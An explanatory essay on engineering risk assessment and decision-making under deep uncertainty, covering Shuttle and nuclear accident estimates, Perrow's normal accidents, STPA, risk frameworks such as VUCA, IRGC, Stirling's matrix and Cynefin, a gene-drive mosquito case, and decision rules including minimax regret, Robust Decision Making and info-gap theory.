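These estimates are much better than 1 in 100,000, but the analysts behind the last row knew about both accidents, which makes their estimate less impressive. NASA's final model, applied in hindsight, put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. To see what a careful assessment would have predicted without hindsight, Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the risk in the full model was about five times that in the reduced version.

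The hindsight figure also comes from a model, so the factor of five is rough. Both accidents came from hazards that engineers had already listed. They knew that cold could make the rubber O-rings in the booster joints fail, and that foam falling off the fuel tank could damage the Shuttle, but they assigned these hazards the wrong probabilities.

Feynman describes how such a probability can go wrong. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would survive erosion three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a new bridge does not have a safety factor of three if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The O-ring was likewise not supposed to erode. The officials were also reassured by the 24 safe flights before the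 accident, but even if each flight had a 1 in 12 risk of disaster, a run of 24 safe flights would happen about one time in eight.

### How many meltdowns?

The best-known early estimate for nuclear power, from the American Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s, was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for a year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in that time, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

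With only three accidents, it matters how one counts them. Benjamin and colleagues treat Fukushima as one accident because it had one initiating event, but three reactors melted down there. Counting reactors gives five, or one in 3,000. Analysts who count every accident that damaged a core have reached eight, or about one in 1,900. The prediction was a rate per reactor, which is a reason to count reactors, but three meltdowns with a shared cause are not three independent pieces of evidence that the rate was wrong.

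People also disagree about which reactors and years to include. The study covered American plants, but Chernobyl was a Soviet design. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate, and only one, Fukushima, happened in the next 11,000. Reactors may have become safer, or the early years may have been unlucky. If the predicted rate had been right for all these reactors, the chance of three or more accidents by 2012 would have been about 4 per cent, which is a reason to doubt the prediction but does not refute it.

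Benjamin and colleagues find that the study did well on the risks it covered. It had not modelled the poor control-room instruments that made Three Mile Island much worse, and the operators' actions at Chernobyl were beyond the scope of existing analyses. Without those two accidents, the rate is one in 15,000, close to the prediction. This comparison helps improve the models, but people who live near a reactor also face the risks that nobody modelled.

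Even if core melts are rare, the risk might not be low. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) finds that accidents have become less frequent but more severe. It estimates that, with 388 reactors in operation, there is a 50 per cent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

The estimates for newer designs are far lower. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, reports that the French company Areva claimed one core-damage incident in 1.6 million years for each of its EPR reactors. The record of older reactors cannot refute this estimate because their design is different. But by the same arithmetic as for software, confirming it would take nearly 5 million reactor-years without an incident, or more than 12,000 years for a fleet of 388 EPRs.

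### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow offered one explanation for why models miss so much. He thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. For instance, a pipe may serve two subsystems, or a leak in one machine may drip onto the controls of another. Tight coupling means that each step follows so quickly from the last that nobody has time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes rarely kill anyone. A dam is tightly coupled, but people understand fairly well how it can fail.

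A nuclear reactor has both properties. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators assumed it was shut. From other instrument readings, they concluded that the reactor had too much water, and they reduced the emergency cooling. None of these problems would have been alarming alone. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, however rare they are. He also warned that extra safety devices can make things worse, since each one adds new interactions.

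Perrow's theory fits some disasters better than others. The Shuttle accidents came from known weaknesses that NASA had tolerated for years, and there was plenty of time to think between flights. Other scholars point to organisations that run hazardous systems with few accidents. Benjamin and colleagues cite the principles of Admiral Rickover, who built the American nuclear navy. These included having spare staff as well as spare equipment, and making a serious effort to learn from mistakes. Perrow's supporters can reply that these organisations have been lucky so far. His theory is difficult to test because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, which makes it difficult to say how many accidents it predicts.

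### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with the 27 student programs, is more concerned with accidents in which every component does what its designers intended. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation's software expected thruster data in metric units and another organisation supplied it in Imperial units. An analyst who examined how each part might break would not have found the mismatch.

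Leveson treats safety as a matter of control instead. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA, has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which conditions could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with the commands going one way and the feedback coming back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
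4. Work out how each of these could happen, including cases where the controller acts sensibly on a false picture of the situation.

In the paint warehouse, a heat sensor reports to a computer, and the computer starts and stops the sprinkler pumps. Step 3 is to identify when stopping the pumps would be dangerous, such as while something is still burning. Step 4 is to work out why the computer would stop them then. Perhaps the water has cooled the sensor while the fire continues under a shelf. The sensor correctly reports a low temperature, the computer stops the pumps as specified, and the warehouse burns down even though no part has failed.

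A fault tree could also include this sequence, but only if somebody had already thought of it. STPA's questions make it more likely that somebody will, but don't guarantee it. STPA can help engineers improve the sprinklers, but it produces no probabilities, so the owners can't use it to determine whether the remaining risk is below their limit.

### Why are airliners so reliable?

In his book *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist John Downer tries to explain how modern airliners can be so safe if tests and calculations can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. He argues that aviation's reliability comes from long experience with designs that change slowly. Airlines fly an enormous number of hours, investigators study the crashes closely, and manufacturers keep most of what has worked. A new airliner therefore reuses parts and principles whose flaws have already been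 found, often through fatal accidents. On this view, regulators are right to trust airliners, mainly because of the service record and much less because of the calculations. A reactor maker can do the same paperwork without earning the same trust, because there are far fewer reactors and a serious accident does too much harm to be an acceptable way to find flaws.

The history of space rockets supports him. Benjamin and colleagues found that 28 per cent of early launches failed across 19 families of launchers, compared with 7 per cent over the long run. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that probabilistic assessments underestimate early failures because they usually model a mature vehicle, after flights and tests have exposed many of its faults. The American Delta rocket was an exception. Its engineers started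 from an older rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues found almost no hidden risk in Delta's early flights, but hidden risks roughly tripled the total risk in the early flights of Atlas, which engineers had designed from scratch.

But a change that looks small may have large effects. Littlewood and Strigini point out that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that cannot bear it. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the Shuttle's fuel tank, more debris began to hit the Shuttle, and total risk rose by about 80 per cent, according to the later estimate. Slow change works only if people watch for the effects of each change and leave enough time for them to appear.

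### Are the calculations still worth doing?

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment can accept most of this and reply that tracing how failures spread shows engineers where a system is weak, which matters more than the total probability. Benjamin and colleagues agree that the method is generally good at finding combinations of component failures. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, although its share is hard to separate from the effect of experience. Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability because, if nobody has good grounds to believe in a rate of one failure per billion hours, it is better for a calculation to show that before the aircraft flies.

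The defenders are right about weaknesses that the model includes. In the warehouse, the shared cause of pump failure deserved attention whether it accounted for 3 per cent of failures or 10. But the ranking of weak points comes from the same numbers as the estimate of total risk. If the risk before *Challenger* was five times what a careful assessment would have found, the calculation left out about four-fifths of it, and most of that came from the booster joints and the foam. A manager who spent the safety budget according to the ranking would have spent too little on both. The ranking is most useful for comparing well-understood parts, such as pumps with long service records, and least useful for judging unfamiliar dangers.

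Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the total calculated risk for what the model has missed. Their historical comparisons imply multiplying the total by about 5 for the early Shuttle, by 4 to 10 for reactors, by 10 for the first Soyuz rockets, which Soviet engineers developed in a hurry, and by barely more than 1 for Delta. Reporting a corrected total is more honest than reporting an uncorrected one. However, choosing the multiplier requires knowing how a new system resembles the old ones, and a range from 1 to 10 makes it easy for analysts to choose the number they hope is right.

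A much simpler method, counting past failures, worked quite well for the Shuttle. NASA's range safety officer looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman guessed that great care might reduce this to around 1 in 100 for each booster, or 1 in 50 for a Shuttle, which had two. The 1 in 50 figure was pessimistic, since the boosters destroyed one Shuttle in 135 flights, but it was far closer than the managers' estimate. The officer could make his estimate only because so many rockets had already flown.

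## What do frameworks for volatile, uncertain, complex and ambiguous risks recommend?

NASA's range safety officer could estimate the Shuttle's risk by counting failures among thousands of earlier rockets, but a new technology may have no such record. Managers and regulators can instead use one of several frameworks to identify what makes a situation hard to predict and choose a response that suits that difficulty. The best known is VUCA, which stands for volatile, uncertain, complex and ambiguous.

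### Where VUCA came from

The acronym VUCA comes from the US Army War College, which trains senior officers. The college's library has collected evidence on the term's origin, but nobody has established who coined it. Curriculum papers from autumn 1987 already use it, apparently because the college's commandant had ordered a review of its courses. In 1992 Herbert Barber, a professor there, wrote that the college had taken the ideas from *Leaders*, a book by the management scholars Warren Bennis and Burt Nanus. A study project at the college that year credited a General Thurman instead.

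Barber said only that the college derived its ideas from Bennis and Nanus, so someone else may have put the four words together, though popular accounts often name those two as the inventors. The term appears in the 1987 papers, two years before the Berlin Wall fell, so it did not originate as a response to the confusing world after the Cold War. That story is still common, and the introduction to Kan, Whitt and Hill's *Is “VUCA” a Useful Term or Is It All “VUCA’ed” Up?* repeats it.

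Business schools later took the term up. In *Leading in a 'VUCA' world*, Casey (2014), a retired general, describes an invitation to address business students in North Carolina on the subject. As the term has spread, its meaning has become too loose to be very informative. An essay from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) keeps the label but replaces all four words, proposing a "VUCA 2.0" for the age of AI that stands for veracity instability, unmodellability, cognitive asymmetry and autonomous agency.

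### Four conditions and four responses

In *What a difference a word makes*, Bennett and Lemoine (2014) separate VUCA into its parts. They argue that each part needs a different response, so leaders who treat VUCA as one condition put their resources in the wrong place. The last column below applies their scheme to an imaginary airline.

| Condition | Meaning | Response | At the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
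| Volatility | Change is frequent and sometimes unpredictable, but people understand the situation | Build slack | Fuel prices jump about, so it keeps a cash reserve |
| Uncertainty | People understand cause and effect, but not whether an event will matter much | Gather information | A rival may start a price war, so it studies the rival's finances |
| Complexity | There are many connected parts, which need not be changing at all | Restructure the organisation to match | It flies to 40 countries with different rules, so it sets up regional legal teams |
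| Ambiguity | There is no precedent, and nobody knows what causes what | Experiment | It is thinking of running electric air taxis, so it tries one short route |

The distinctions have some practical value. If the airline responded to volatile fuel prices by paying for more research, it would probably learn little, because it already knows why prices move. A cash reserve would help it more with fuel prices, but would not help it find out whether anybody wants to fly in an air taxi.

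The scheme is useful only if volatility, uncertainty, complexity and ambiguity do not usually all occur at once. Lemoine, in *Leading through volatility and uncertainty*, says that most business climates, including the one COVID-19 created, do not combine all four. strategy+business' *Leading in an Increasingly VUCA World* disagrees, arguing that breaking VUCA into smaller parts and countering each in turn will not make it go away, because too much lies outside anyone's control. That is true, but Bennett and Lemoine do not promise to make it go away. A cash reserve, for example, can help an airline cope with volatile fuel prices even though it does not stabilize them.

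### Three other ways of sorting problems

VUCA is advice for the leaders of one organisation. The International Risk Governance Council, a non-profit body that advises policymakers, is more concerned with risks that fall on the public. IRGC (2017) sorts these risks by the state of knowledge about them. The classes come from work by Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, and Renn chaired the team that wrote the original framework. Each class has its own strategy:

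- **Simple.** Everyone can see what causes the harm, so a regulator applies routine rules.
- **Complex.** Cause and effect are hard to trace, as in a power grid. Experts pool their evidence and build models, and engineers add safety margins.
- **Uncertain.** Even experts lack the evidence to say what will happen. IRGC's example is synthetic biology. People should contain the activity, proceed in small steps that they can reverse, and prepare to recover from surprises.
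- **Ambiguous.** People read the same evidence differently or disagree about what matters, as they do over genetically modified crops. The remedy is discussion that includes the public.

A risk can belong to several classes at once. IRGC recommends involving more people as the problem gets harder, starting with the regulator's own staff for a simple risk and adding outside experts, then affected groups, and finally the general public. It also recommends studying people's concerns about a risk as well as its physical effects, and keeping the people who assess a risk separate from those who decide what to do about it.

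Andy Stirling, whose distinctions Scoones borrowed, starts from two questions. How much do we know about the possible outcomes, and how much do we know about their probabilities? The answers give a matrix with four cells:

| | Outcomes are clear and agreed | Outcomes are disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Good grounds for probabilities** | Risk: calculate | Ambiguity: deliberate, and show how the conclusion changes with people's values |
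| **No good grounds for probabilities** | Uncertainty: use scenarios, and test how far the result depends on the assumptions | Ignorance: monitor, keep commitments reversible, and pursue several options at once |

The ambiguity cell covers cases where the probability of an event is known but people disagree about the event, which can happen even when it is certain or has already occurred. For example, everyone may accept that a new dam flooded a village and still disagree about whether the dam did more harm than good. Stirling treats the four cells as aspects that a single problem can have at the same time, so an analyst does not need to fit the whole problem into one of them.

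The management writer David Snowden created the last scheme, Cynefin (a Welsh word for habitat), and set it out for business leaders with Mary Boone in 2007. It sorts situations mainly by how cause relates to effect. In a simple situation, the right answer is obvious. In a complicated one, such as a strange noise in an engine, an expert can find it. In a complex one, such as a change in a company's culture, people can see what caused what only afterwards, so leaders should try several small experiments that are "safe to fail" and expand those that work. In a chaotic one, such as a fire, leaders should act first and analyse later. A fifth category covers cases where nobody can tell which of the other four applies.

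### One word with several meanings

"Ambiguity" appears in most of these schemes, and in decision theory too, but it does not mean the same thing in each.

| Where the word appears | What "ambiguity" means | What its users conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg and later decision theorists | The outcomes are clear but their odds are not | Many people prefer bets with known odds |
| Bennett and Lemoine | There is no precedent, and nobody knows what causes what | Experiment |
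| IRGC | People interpret the same evidence differently, or hold different values | Include the public in the discussion |
| Stirling's matrix | People disagree about how to describe or value the outcomes, whatever the odds | Deliberate, and report the disagreement |
| Cynefin | It is not one of the categories | None |

Ellsberg's ambiguity is what Stirling calls uncertainty, and Bennett and Lemoine's is close to what Stirling calls ignorance. These differences can lead to mistakes. A regulator who reads in one report that a technology is ambiguous and looks up the remedy in another could start a field trial when the first report's author wanted a public debate.

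### Emerging risks

The schemes so far start from a risk that somebody has already noticed. In 2023 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 31050, for emerging risks, which are new or changing risks with little data and few verified facts. It supplements ISO 31000 and keeps its basic cycle. It mainly adds advice on collecting and interpreting information continuously, so that an organisation learns about a risk while it develops, and on building enough resilience to cope if the organisation learns too late. IRGC (2015) had already issued similar guidelines, which begin with making sense of early signs and exploring how they might develop.

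This fills a gap in the routine for the paint warehouse, where the engineers listed the hazards near the beginning. But most early signs come to nothing, and an organisation that follows up every one will run out of staff. It therefore needs some view of which signs are likely to matter.

In *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, Spitz and Desbiey go further and want to shift attention from how likely events are to how large their effects could be. Their framework has three parts: antifragile, anticipatory and agility. Being antifragile means building an organisation that can gain from shocks, for instance by holding cash to invest while indebted rivals are failing. Being anticipatory means imagining what might happen, using scenarios or a "premortem", in which a team asks before a project starts what could make it fail. Agility means learning by trial and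 error and changing course as conditions change.

They illustrate these ideas but do not test them, and one of their illustrations is weak. They suggest that a premortem at NASA might have brought out the worry about *Challenger*'s O-rings, though they admit this is speculation. But the engineers had already raised that worry, and some of them had argued against launching in the cold, so NASA mainly needed managers who would act on the warning.

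A company also cannot decide how much cash to hold by considering only the size of the consequences. If it ignored probability, it would save as much for a meteorite strike as for a recession. In practice, people who use the framework will rely on rough probabilities without writing them down.

### Should a government release gene-drive mosquitoes?

Malaria, which is spread by mosquitoes, kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Biologists can engineer mosquitoes that are much worse at carrying the parasite, but an ordinary inserted gene would not spread, because a mosquito passes each of its two copies of a gene to only half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

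Let *q* be the drive's share of the gene copies in a population. Assume that mosquitoes mate at random, that the copying always works and that carriers breed as well as other mosquitoes. A young mosquito then lacks the drive only if it received a copy without the drive from both parents, which has a probability of (1 − *q*)². All the others will pass on the drive every time, so its share in the next generation is

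*q*′ = 1 − (1 − *q*)².

If the drive starts at 1 per cent, its share rises to about 2 per cent, then 4, then 8, and passes 99 per cent in the ninth generation, which mosquitoes can reach in roughly a year. An ordinary gene that gave no advantage would stay near 1 per cent. Real drives copy themselves less perfectly, and some are instead meant to wipe out the population by making females infertile. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London wiped out caged mosquitoes this way within 7 to 11 generations.

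Suppose that a government has to decide whether to release such mosquitoes.

Under Bennett and Lemoine's definitions, the release is mainly ambiguous because it has no precedent, so the government should experiment. It is also uncertain, which calls for research, and complex, because mosquitoes cross borders and the government would need a joint body with its neighbours. Cage experiments are a sensible start, but they leave out most of the predators, weather and competing species that make the outcome hard to foresee. To study those, researchers would have to release the drive outdoors, and if it worked as designed, it could spread across much of a continent.

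In IRGC's scheme the release is complex, uncertain and ambiguous at once, and "ambiguous" now refers to the disagreement over whether anyone should alter or eliminate a wild species. Ecologists would model the effects. Because the evidence is thin, researchers would begin with sterile mosquitoes, or with a drive designed to die out after a few generations, and move on to a self-sustaining drive only if that went well. Before any release, the people who live in the area would discuss whether it should happen at all.

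Someone using Stirling's matrix would split the decision into several questions:

- How quickly will mosquitoes evolve resistance to the drive? Cage experiments give some basis for probabilities, so this is partly a matter of risk.
- Will another species that carries malaria move in? Everyone can describe this outcome, but nobody has good odds for it. Analysts should try several assumptions and publish all the results.
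- Would it be bad if the species disappeared? Some people would count that as a loss even if it were certain to save lives, and many parents would not. This is ambiguity in Stirling's sense.
- What has nobody thought of? That is a reason to prefer measures that people can reverse, and to keep paying for bed nets, drugs and vaccines whatever happens with the drive.

The three approaches lead to the same laboratory work but to different next steps. Bennett and Lemoine's advice leads to a field trial. IRGC's leads to a public discussion and then, perhaps, to a field trial with mosquitoes that cannot take over the wild population. Stirling's matrix counts against any self-sustaining release, because nobody knows how to reverse one, and supports spending on several other measures as well.

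If the drive would work, delaying it also does harm, because each year of delay means a great many deaths, which are as irreversible as anything the mosquitoes might do. None of the three approaches includes a way to weigh those deaths against an unknown ecological harm, so a government would need a separate decision rule, such as a precautionary one.

### Has anyone tested the advice?

Taskan, Junça-Silva and Caetano (2022), in *Clarifying the conceptual map of VUCA*, searched the literature from 1999 to 2021 and found 833 papers, of which 26 met their criteria. Too few of those 26 were empirical to establish what effect the VUCA framework has had on businesses.

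Most of the empirical work consists of employee surveys. Öztuna asked 258 office workers in Istanbul about VUCA, their company's culture and whether they intended to stay in their jobs. In *Being Affected By VUCA Factors?*, Döner and Efeoğlu (2023) built a questionnaire to measure people's exposure to VUCA and gave the final version to 420 employees in the car industry. The answers fell into four groups with only moderate correlations between them, and Döner and Efeoğlu take this as evidence that VUCA's four dimensions are distinct but connected.

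The questions do not support that conclusion, because most of them are about the respondent's character. The uncertainty items include "I can't stand being taken by surprise", and the complexity items include "I can find workable solutions to seemingly unsolvable problems". Someone in a very routine job could agree with both. People who scored high on complexity also tended to score low on volatility, which makes sense if the complexity items measure confidence but is strange if they measure how complex a workplace is. The survey shows that four attitudes differ from each other, but not that workplaces have four separate conditions.

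A direct test would be to advise some companies in volatile markets to build slack and others to run experiments, then compare how they did. Neither survey did anything like this. The evidence for the schemes aimed at regulators is not much better, since it comes mainly from case studies in which an analyst applies the categories to a problem and finds them helpful. It is hard to tell from such a case what would have happened without the categories.

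### Do the labels help anyone decide?

One criticism of the frameworks is that their labels overlap. Taskan and colleagues found several overlaps among VUCA's four terms, and in a discussion at the War College, Kan and colleagues treated the acronym as having no real meaning. Overlap does little harm when the responses are cheap and compatible. It matters more in a case like the mosquitoes, where three of the four labels applied. The government could not follow all of the advice, because it could not use an outdoor release to gather information and also wait for that information before deciding on the release.

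The labels also don't measure the problems they describe. Suppose our airline decides that its fleet is subject to volatile breakdowns and that it needs slack. The label "volatile" doesn't help it choose between one spare aircraft and five, because it doesn't distinguish a fleet with one breakdown a month from a fleet with one a day. The airline could work out the number from its maintenance records, but then it would be doing ordinary risk management and would hardly need the label. Without records, it could still call the breakdowns volatile but wouldn't know how many spares to keep.

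For the same reason, the frameworks contain no rule for when to stop research and deliberation. More information is nearly always useful, and people can deliberate about values indefinitely. In standard decision theory, research is worth its cost if it is likely enough to change the decision and the change would be valuable enough. That calculation requires probabilities, which the government lacks in the hard cases. So officials can use the same framework to justify either another five years of study or a release next spring.

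The advice to experiment has a more serious weakness, because it works only if people can survive the experiment going wrong. Our airline can close a failed taxi route and lose a little money. Snowden and Boone improve on the advice by requiring experiments to be safe to fail. However, in a complex situation, as they define it, people can see what caused what only afterwards, so it is hard to be sure beforehand that a failure will stay small. Physical limits sometimes provide that assurance. Sterile mosquitoes, unlike those carrying a self-sustaining gene drive, leave no descendants, so their release ends by itself whatever else the researchers have misunderstood.

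Defenders of the frameworks can accept all this and say that the frameworks help people decide beforehand whether a calculation would mean anything, and are not meant to replace one. *Risk and uncertainty in the digital ecosystem* (van den Berg, 2026) makes this case for cybersecurity. Risk management suits events that leave plenty of records, such as small delays on a commuter's subway journey. For rare surprises, such as being killed by a falling coconut, van den Berg recommends general preparedness and building security into products from the start.

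Auditors and regulators still tend to ask for the same risk assessment in both cases, and a company that has to give a number will give one even without evidence for it. If it can write "we have no basis for a number" instead, the people who rely on the assessment at least know that the risk hasn't been quantified. That would have been a more honest answer than the Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The benefit is modest, but it doesn't depend on the labels being precise.

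The frameworks can also be defended for bringing in people whom a calculation would leave out, though this applies much more to IRGC's scheme and Stirling's than to VUCA. Regulatory Frontlines' *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(3)* (2019) recommends IRGC's framework as a blueprint or checklist for regulators because it makes them account for how they pick problems as well as how they fix them. In the mosquito case, a count of lives saved would leave out whether the villagers had agreed to the release. Consulting them takes time, and those who turn up may not represent the rest, so consultation doesn't guarantee a better decision.

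But outsiders sometimes know things the experts do not. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government stopped farmers there from selling their sheep. Its scientists expected the problem to pass in about three weeks, but the last restrictions did not end until 2012. The scientists had relied on measurements from clay soils, whereas the hills are largely peat, which holds caesium in a form that grass can take up. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, describes an experiment in which the scientists penned sheep on small plots to test a soil treatment. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in pens. The scientists went ahead, but later gave up the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

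## How can a policy be chosen without agreed probabilities?

The government in the gene-drive mosquito case had plenty of advice on how to study its problem, but no rule for deciding what to do. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, some of which need no probabilities.

Suppose that a seaside town has to decide whether to build a barrier. Nobody knows how far the sea will rise, so the council considers three futures. The table shows what each policy would cost, in millions, counting both construction and flood damage:

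| Policy | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 10 | 90 | 400 |
| Extendable barrier | 40 | 50 | 110 |
| High barrier | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The extendable barrier is a low wall on foundations strong enough to carry a higher one later.

### Four decision rules

The standard rule is to go by expected value. The council multiplies each cost by the probability of that future, adds up the results for each policy, and picks the policy with the lowest total. Suppose everyone accepts a 15 per cent chance of a medium rise, but the councillors disagree about *p*, the chance of a high rise. The chance of a low rise is then 0.85 − *p*, and the expected costs are:

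- No barrier: 10(0.85 − *p*) + 90 × 0.15 + 400*p* = 22 + 390*p*
- Extendable barrier: 40(0.85 − *p*) + 50 × 0.15 + 110*p* = 41.5 + 70*p*
- High barrier: 100

Having no barrier is cheapest when *p* is below about 6 per cent, and the extendable barrier is cheapest when *p* is between about 6 and 84 per cent. A councillor who puts the chance of a high rise at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent will therefore both vote for the extendable barrier.

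A council that doesn't want to use probabilities at all can use the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, and pick the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst costs are 400 million, 110 million and 100 million, so it builds the high barrier. Compared with the extendable barrier, the high barrier costs 60 million more if the rise is low and 50 million more if it is medium, but saves 10 million if the rise is high.

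Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, uses an example to show how cautious this rule is. Someone may open one of several envelopes and keep the money inside. One envelope contains either 201 or 202 dollars. Another contains either 2 dollars or one of five amounts ranging from about 100,000 to 500 million dollars. A person who follows maximin chooses the envelope with 201 or 202 dollars.

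Leonard Savage suggested looking at regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. The lowest costs in the three futures are 10, 50 and 100, and subtracting them from the first table gives the regrets:

| Policy | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 0 | 40 | 300 | 300 |
| Extendable barrier | 30 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
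| High barrier | 90 | 50 | 0 | 90 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the council picks the policy with the smallest worst regret, which is the extendable barrier.

The last rule is satisficing, a word Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s for settling on something good enough. Analysts who work on deep uncertainty usually combine it with robustness and prefer policies that are good enough in as many futures as possible. The council first has to say what "good enough" means. If it can afford 120 million, both barriers are acceptable in all three futures. If it can afford 105 million, only the high barrier is acceptable in all three. If it can afford 80 million, no policy is acceptable in all three, but the extendable barrier is acceptable in two, having no barrier in one, and the high barrier in none.

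### Robust Decision Making

A real council would face far more than three futures, and it would not start with a finished table. Robust Decision Making, or RDM, is a procedure that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND for building such a table and learning from it. In older forms of scenario planning, people write two or three stories about the future and plan for each. In RDM, a computer simulates hundreds or thousands of futures. The council and its analysts would go through five steps:

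1. Frame the problem. They list the goals, the candidate policies, the uncertain factors outside the council's control, and a model that connects them. The factors might include the sea's rise, the number of storms and the price of concrete.
2. Run every policy in many futures. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors. The analysts don't have to say how likely any combination is, only that it is plausible.
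3. Find the conditions in which each policy fails.
4. Compare the trade-offs. One policy may fail only when storms become frequent, and another only when concrete is expensive.
5. Revise. They design new policies that avoid the failures they found, search for futures in which those policies fail too, and repeat the analysis.

The third step is scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a quantitative method in which a scenario is a set of futures where a proposed policy misses its goals. Suppose the extendable barrier goes over budget in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. A program looks for a short description that fits most of these failures and few other futures. It might find that 180 futures combine a rise of over 80 centimetres with a doubling in the price of concrete, and that the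 barrier goes over budget in 150 of those.

Analysts judge such a description by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall within the description, here 150 out of 200, or 75 per cent. Density is the share of futures within the description that are failures, here 150 out of 180, or 83 per cent. A looser description, such as "over 60 centimetres", would usually raise coverage and lower density. Analysts also want a description short enough to discuss at a council meeting.

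*Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert, 2012) argues that scenarios should be summaries of this kind, showing where a proposed policy is vulnerable. The councillors can then narrow their debate to whether a large rise and expensive concrete are likely to occur together, and whether a fixed-price contract for the extension would solve the problem.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), a philosophical examination of RDM, describes an early application. David Robalino and Lempert wanted to know when governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. They modelled many different agents whose decisions about energy use affect the economy and later decisions. Some inputs were well known, such as the pre-industrial carbon dioxide concentration of about 280 parts per million. For others they had only a range. For example,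 the elasticity of economic growth with respect to energy costs could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. At 0.1, a 10 per cent rise in costs changes growth by 1 per cent.

There were too many possible combinations to run, so a search program selected 1,611 to represent the rest. Robalino and Lempert then varied the five factors that mattered most for the decision, held the others at their averages, and compared the regret of a tax, a subsidy and both together. A tax and subsidy together could do better than a tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology improved with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. Using both was the better choice when there was at least a moderate chance both of severe climate damage and of an economy that behaved in these ways. Like the town's 6 per cent, this result shows what governments would have to believe to prefer one policy, but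 not whether they should believe it.

RDM has also helped with water planning in southern California. Lempert and David Groves (2010) tested the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves an area east of Los Angeles. They found that the plan could become very expensive if rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. Allowing the agency to update the plan as conditions changed removed 72 per cent of the high-cost outcomes. Also expanding water recycling and underground storage early raised that figure to over 80 per cent. These are percentages of simulated outcomes, and they would match the reduction in the agency's actual risk only if each future appeared in the simulations about as often as it is likely to occur.

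### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a method that begins with a single best estimate. The council then asks how wrong that estimate could be before a policy stops being acceptable.

To use it for the barrier, suppose that the low, medium and high rises are 20, 50 and 100 centimetres, and that costs change along a straight line between them. The council's best estimate is 30 centimetres, and it can afford 80 million. Without a barrier, the cost stays within that limit up to a rise of about 46 centimetres, which is about 16 centimetres above the estimate. With the extendable barrier, it does so up to 75 centimetres, which is 45 above the estimate. The high barrier costs more than 80 million even if the estimate is right. The extendable barrier is therefore the most robust of the three options.

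In general, let *ũ* be the estimate and *U*(*α*, *ũ*) the set of all values within a distance *α* of it. If *C*(*q*, *u*) is the cost of policy *q* when the true value is *u*, and *c* is the highest acceptable cost, the robustness of *q* is

*α̂*(*q*, *c*) = the largest *α* for which *C*(*q*, *u*) ≤ *c* for every *u* in *U*(*α*, *ũ*).

Ben-Haim also defines an "opportuneness" function, which gives the smallest error in the estimate that would make a windfall possible. Having no barrier would cost 20 million or less if the sea rose about 6 centimetres less than expected, whereas either barrier would always cost more than that.

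Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has spent years criticising the theory. His main objection is that the method examines only values near the estimate, although its users say they need it because their estimate is poor. He proves that widening the range of possible values does not change the result once the range extends a little beyond the most robust policy's safe region. In the town, the extendable barrier's robustness is 45 centimetres whether the sea could rise by one metre or by ten.

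Suppose an engineer offers the town a floating barrier. It costs 60 million for any rise up to two metres, except that it jams, with terrible results, if the rise is between 40 and 42 centimetres. Its robustness is only 10 centimetres, so info-gap theory ranks it below the extendable barrier, which fails at every rise above 75 centimetres. That ranking seems wrong if the council has little faith in its estimate.

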